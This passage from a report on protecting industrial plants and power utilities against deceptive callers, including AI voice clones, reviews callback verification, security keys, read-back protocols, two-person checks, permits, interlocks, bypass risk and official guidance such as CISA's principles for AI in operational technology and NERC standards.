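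This calculation assumes that the operator and the software make mistakes independently. A bad phone line could cause both to flag a genuine supervisor. The operator might never report a calm caller with a routine request, so nobody would run the detector.

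## Procedures and equipment that limit what a deceived person can do

Operators who trust a caller have no reason to report the call or check it with a detector. Plants therefore also need defences that work when nobody suspects anything. Some are procedures that make people check every important request, and others are devices that block a dangerous command no matter who gives it. Researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these defences. The others are supported by engineering judgement, which is very strong for some physical limits and weaker for most procedures.

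### Confirming who is asking

With out-of-band verification, the person who receives a request hangs up, finds the supposed sender's number in the company's directory, and calls back. A voice clone doesn't help the attacker, because the call reaches the person being impersonated. This check comes after the operator has believed the request, so it can stop even someone who is completely convinced.

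Hospitals have long faced the same problem with telephone orders. Patient Safety Solutions' *Verbal Orders* (2012) passes on the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' advice that nurses who don't recognise a caller should ask for a number, check it against the staff directory and call back, and should ask anyone they can't verify to speak to a nursing supervisor. A survey of hospital policies found that about 64% of academic medical centres and about 10% of smaller and community hospitals had some way of verifying callers. The survey counted written policies, so it doesn't show how often nurses followed them or whether the policies stopped any false orders.

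A nurse at one small hospital said the staff knew all the doctors' voices, but the hospital had many new nurses and its doctors changed constantly. Even where staff do know every doctor's voice, an attacker could now use a voice clone to exploit their confidence.

Calling back can also fail. Patient Safety Solutions describes a teenage hospital employee who answered pages meant for on-call doctors and gave orders for six patients. The nurses had presumably paged the doctor through the proper channel, so whoever responded seemed genuine. A callback therefore works best if it reaches a desk or device that only the right person can answer. It also has to reach whoever first gave the order, as the Fideuram fraud showed.

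Shared codes are quicker, but a fixed code protects a plant only until someone overhears it or gives it away. Changing the code after each use makes an overheard code useless, but an attacker can still persuade someone to read out the current one. The personal question that reportedly ended the false call at Ferrari worked as an improvised code.

### Logins that people cannot give away

A deceived employee can type a password or texted code into a fake page. Security keys and passkeys avoid this weakness because they store a separate secret for each website and use it only when the browser is at the genuine address. An employee who believes a fraudulent message and tries to log in therefore has nothing to reveal that would let the attacker in.

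The evidence for physical security keys is unusually good. Google reported in 2019 that texted codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks on the accounts it studied, while nobody who used only security keys fell victim. Google sells such keys, so it had an interest in the result. In 2022, however, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake login page, and the attackers still couldn't get in without the employees' keys.

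A help desk that resets logins for any persuasive caller would undo this protection, as the allegations about Clorox suggest. Login methods that rely on a phone can also fail if an attacker steals the phone or hijacks its number. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, includes this scenario in its *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025). A secure login also doesn't stop an engineer from logging in properly and then making a harmful change at a caller's request.

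### Repeating an order back

NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002) sets out how grid staff must give and receive spoken instructions. The receiver repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word, and the issuer confirms the repetition or reissues the instruction. If the receiver doesn't answer or hasn't understood, the issuer must take some other action. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved this version in April 2015. Its order, *Communications Reliability Standards*, lists this three-part communication among the reasons the standard would improve reliability.

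Reading orders back seems to prevent mistakes. Patient Safety Solutions reports that more than 9% of orders on a children's ward in Cincinnati contained errors, most often in the dose. The rate fell to zero after staff began entering orders during the ward round and reading them back. The hospital made both changes together, so reading back may explain only part of the improvement. An older study found that spoken orders contained fewer errors than written or computerised ones even before such reforms.

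None of the seven requirements in COM-002 obliges the person giving an instruction to prove who they are. If the caller is an impostor, the operator repeats the false order and the impostor confirms it. This exchange may even help the attacker by correcting a misheard detail before the operator acts. It would be a real check if the operator had called a known number.

Some companies add a rule about identity. The Snohomish County Public Utility District (SnoPUD) in Washington State requires employees who give or take switching orders to identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are speaking to, according to SnoPUD's *Communications*. The rule rightly treats identity as separate from accuracy, but an employee who relies on a familiar voice could still obey a voice clone.

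Two hospital frauds show why staff need to check both the caller and the order. In one, a teenager's orders went unnoticed for a while because they were medically appropriate. In the other, a friend of a patient with AIDS telephoned an order for insulin in an apparent attempt to end the patient's life. Reviewing the dose might have caught the insulin order but not the teenager's orders, whereas verifying the caller could have caught both. At a plant, only checking the order itself protects against a request from a genuine supervisor who has been deceived.

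COM-002 could indirectly help accident investigators. Many companies can use voice recordings to show that they follow it, and they must keep those recordings for at least 90 days. After an accident, a recording could show that an operator had followed a false order.

### When a second person is an independent check

The two-person rule also adds a check by someone else. Having someone to share doubts with may have helped the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study. How much the rule protects a plant depends on whether the second person has any information that the attacker did not supply.

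| What the second person relies on | What the check could catch |
|---|---|
| The same caller on the same line | An order that is plainly dangerous |
| The same control-room screen | Very little if the readings are false |
| A separate call to the supposed sender | A false identity |
| A gauge or a colleague at the equipment | False readings |
| The written plan for the day's work | A job that nobody scheduled |

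Patient Safety Solutions recommends that a second authorised person listen in on telephone orders for high-risk drugs such as insulin. This is a sensible protection against mishearing, but an impostor could deceive both listeners. In the simulated resuscitations, many hospital teams followed a false order even though several people heard it.

It would be better for the first operator to explain the request to a colleague who has not spoken to the caller, and for that colleague to call the supposed sender on a known number. Attackers may try to deceive the colleague beforehand too. AI makes this easier because it can phone several people with matching stories, much as the fraudsters at Arup filled a video call with fake colleagues, but calling the known number would still expose the deception. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with false orders at a plant, so its advantage over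 a second listener is a judgement.

Control software can require two people to approve a command, each from a separate account. This stops a deceived operator from acting alone, but it fails if staff share passwords or if the second person approves commands without checking them.

### Permits, reviews and the right to stop work

Many hazardous jobs at industrial sites need a permit to work, a document that states the job, its location and time, and the required precautions. The person in charge of the equipment signs it before anyone starts. Plants also review changes to equipment, software or alarm limits before making them. Both procedures are slow, which helps against deception because an urgent request has to wait for people the caller has not spoken to.

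The evidence about permits comes mainly from accidents. In 1988, the day shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a pump's safety valve and recorded this on a permit. The night shift had not seen the permit and started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The explosion and fire killed 167 people. A paper permit can therefore fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the workers.

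The person who signs a permit mainly judges whether the job can be done safely, and may accept the stated reason for it. An attacker who gets a genuine permit for a false reason then has a document that reassures everyone else. Companies can reduce this risk by matching each permit to a job in the maintenance plan and confirming unplanned jobs with whoever supposedly requested them.

The right to stop work lets any employee halt a job that seems unsafe without having to prove a superior wrong. It can take effect earlier, after an employee believes a request but before they carry it out. The students who never directly challenged a senior doctor show that people who have this right may not use it.

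An attacker could also exploit the right by inventing a danger, as the hoax callers did with the restaurant staff who broke their own windows. Halting production usually costs only money, but stopping a waterworks or power station can harm people. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone stop a maintenance job immediately, but require a second source of evidence before shutting down an essential service in response to an outside warning.

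### Interlocks and safety systems

Interlocks and safety instrumented systems act at the last step before physical harm. An interlock that blocks a door while a machine is running responds only to the state of the machine, so it works the same way whatever the operator has been told. A safety instrumented system can also act when operators have been deceived into doing nothing, if its sensors are separate from the ones the attacker has falsified.

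Engineers rate these systems by how often they fail when needed. International standards define the three levels most common in industrial processes as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers calculate these figures from component failure data and the time between tests, so the figures are better founded than any estimate of how often an operator would obey a false order. But they cover only equipment faults, not attacks. A safety system also protects only against the hazards its designers considered, and it may allow a harmful action that stays within its limits.

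In 2017, intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block new programming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The plant shut down safely, apparently because of a flaw in the attackers' code.

### Bypasses

Plants can't operate without some way of bypassing these protections. Without a bypass, testing a sensor could trigger a shutdown, and starting up a process can involve conditions that would normally trip the safety system. Staff may also need to override a device that is making an emergency worse. A deceived person who can use a bypass could therefore remove the protection that would have limited the damage.

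If b is the chance that a protection is bypassed when it is needed, and f is the chance that it fails when active, the overall chance of having no protection is

b + (1 − b)f

Suppose a system fails one time in 200 and staff bypass it for about a week each year, or 2% of the time (these figures are invented).

| Situation | Chance of no protection |
|---|---|
| As described | 2.5% |
| Equipment ten times more reliable | 2.0% |
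| Bypassed a tenth as often | 0.7% |

In this example, reducing bypasses does far more good than buying better equipment. The calculation assumes that bypasses happen at random times. If an attacker arranges one just before the dangerous action, the chance that there is no protection is close to 100%, whatever the yearly average.

Common precautions include limiting how long each bypass lasts, showing an alarm while it is active, and adding a temporary substitute protection. A physical key held outside the control room is particularly useful against deception because it brings in someone who hasn't heard the caller's story. This protection is lost if people leave the key in the lock, as the Triton case shows.

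Real emergencies make strict rules hard to keep. NERC's *Cyber Security — Personnel & Training*, the eighth version of a standard known as CIP-004, normally requires staff to complete training and a background check before they get access to important grid systems, but makes an exception for what it calls exceptional circumstances. The exception is reasonable because a repair crew may have to get in immediately, but it also gives attackers a reason to invent an emergency. COM-002, by contrast, rates the risk of failing to repeat an instruction as high during an emergency. Rules for bypasses could follow that example by requiring a quick call to a duty manager, however urgent the request.

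### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Department of Energy, is meant to make the worst outcomes physically impossible or much less severe. CESER, the department's office for energy security, describes it as a set of design practices for building cybersecurity features into physical systems with digital connections.

Engineers begin with the outcomes a plant could not tolerate. They identify what would have to happen for each one, assume that an attacker can control the digital equipment, and look for a physical design change that would still prevent the outcome. For social engineering, they can also assume that an operator wants in good faith to follow the attacker's order.

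A tank that holds only a safe quantity of a chemical limits how much anyone can release at once. A mechanical relief valve opens under pressure without a network connection or a decision by the operator. Spare capacity in power lines offers similar protection, and it sharply reduced the simulated blackouts in London.

The case for these measures rests on physics, and engineers can test each device. No study seems to have compared accidents or successful attacks at sites that adopted the whole approach with those at similar sites that did not. The measures also have drawbacks. A smaller tank needs more frequent deliveries, and rebuilding an old plant is expensive. A deceived maintenance worker could disable even a mechanical device, so permits and inspections are still necessary.

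Physical limits also protect against attacks that deceive nobody. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens industrial controllers. Earlier that month, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers targeting such controllers. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, warned that such activity could leave a process running in a state that nobody in the control room can see. A limit built into the equipment would still work in that situation, when an operator's judgement might fail.

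### What official guidance and sector rules require

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with partners from seven countries, including the US. The document is the main official guidance on AI in industrial control, and following it is voluntary. It advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information.

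CISA's guidance mainly concerns AI that plants install themselves. Its principles do not cover attackers who use AI to deceive staff, but several of its recommendations would help against them. CISA advises training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor or their own observations. It also prefers designs that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. An AI agent on the office network would then have no direct way to send commands to the equipment, though it could still try to persuade someone to do so.

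CISA also recommends recording the actions of AI systems under their own identities, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators could then tell whether a recommendation came from an engineer or an AI system after an incident. These records would not identify an outside agent using a stolen employee account.

The guidance relies heavily on keeping a person involved in important decisions. This protection can be weak. The students in Skitka's study often followed a computer without checking the gauges, and CISA recognises that people may rely too much on AI and lose the skills to operate equipment without it. A person's approval is therefore a much stronger safeguard if the procedure first requires a reading from a separate source.

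US agencies had earlier warned critical infrastructure organisations that deepfakes could be used to deceive employees, including through fraudulent voice messages and the impersonation of executives, as Industrial Cyber reported in *US federal agencies urge critical infrastructure firms to take note*. The agencies were mostly concerned with fraud, disinformation and illegitimate access to company information.

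NERC's rules have a similar focus. They require security reminders every three months and full training at least every 15 months. The standard lists nine training topics, including visitors, electronic access and how to recognise a security incident. It does not name social engineering, though companies can teach it under one of those topics. In its list of emerging risks, NERC defines phishing and social engineering as deception that lets attackers steal login details or get past physical security. This definition does not cover deceiving an operator into following a false order.

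NERC's *Cyber Intrusion Guide for System Operators* (2023) warns that operators may be targets of social engineering and tells them to be suspicious of calls or emails asking for remote access or for information about technical systems and procedures. It encourages a questioning attitude and acknowledges that this will cause some false alarms. The guide is voluntary. Its examples of social engineering involve attackers seeking information or access, but its advice to notify the other operators on duty would also help against a false instruction.

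The industry takes deception seriously. In a NERC survey presented in *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), phishing and social engineering ranked fourth among 21 risks, behind supply-chain attacks, malicious software and insiders. The survey had only 88 responses, and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the exact order may mean little. Buchanan's main remedies are stronger logins for remote access and guidance on email security. These would help prevent break-ins, but a caller can ask an operator to open a breaker without logging in.

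Nuclear plants in the United States follow a separate cybersecurity regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, which requires them to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response, and to train staff and contractors for their security duties. The official description of the sabotage that plants must be able to withstand mentions deceptive actions, but in connection with an attacking force. Interlocks, permits and other safety measures also protect against some false orders, even though they don't mention deception, so a site may have more protection than its cybersecurity rules provide.

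### Delay, workarounds and small utilities

Every check takes time, even when the request is genuine. When NERC was revising its communication rules, one commenter argued that having to repeat an order could worsen an already unstable situation on the grid (NERC, 2013). The commenter did not measure any delay. Reading an order back takes seconds, so the objection would apply more strongly to a callback that takes several minutes.

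A rough calculation can show when a callback is worthwhile. Let q be the share of requests that are false, e the share of false requests the check would catch, L the loss from obeying one, and D the cost of delaying a genuine request. The check is worth making if

q × e × L > (1 − q) × D

Suppose one urgent request in 1,000 is false, a verification check catches 90% of false requests, and obeying one would cost $10 million. The check is worthwhile if delaying a genuine request costs less than about $9,000. These figures are invented, and no plant operator knows what share of its urgent requests are false. Even so, the calculation supports different rules for different actions. Staff should evacuate a building immediately and verify the warning afterwards, because delay could be deadly and leaving does little harm. They should verify before disabling a safety system, because obeying a false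 order could be disastrous.

People also tend to get around slow checks, as doctors and nurses did with the ban on telephone orders at Hofling's hospital. A rule that staff often break can be worse than no rule, because managers believe they have a protection that does not exist. Requiring callbacks for a few dangerous actions will probably benefit a plant more than requiring them for every request.

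Small utilities have a harder problem because they may have only one person on shift. A week has 168 hours, so adding a second person around the clock takes at least 4.2 more employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Crichton and colleagues found that differences in resources strongly affect how well infrastructure companies can manage AI risks, and recommended more mutual assistance, including sharing staff during emergencies.

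Some of these utilities are also exempt from CIP-004, which applies only to companies with grid systems in the high- or medium-impact categories. The American Public Power Association reported that Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, called the growing amount of equipment outside the stricter rules a security risk. Attacks on several small sites at once could do more harm than the impact rating of any one site suggests.

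The second person could be someone at a neighbouring utility or regional control centre, reached by telephone. They would know less about the plant but would not have heard the original caller or seen the local screen, so they might be a more independent check than a colleague in the same room. Calls have to use numbers that both sides have agreed in advance, since an attacker could otherwise pose as the utility or control centre.
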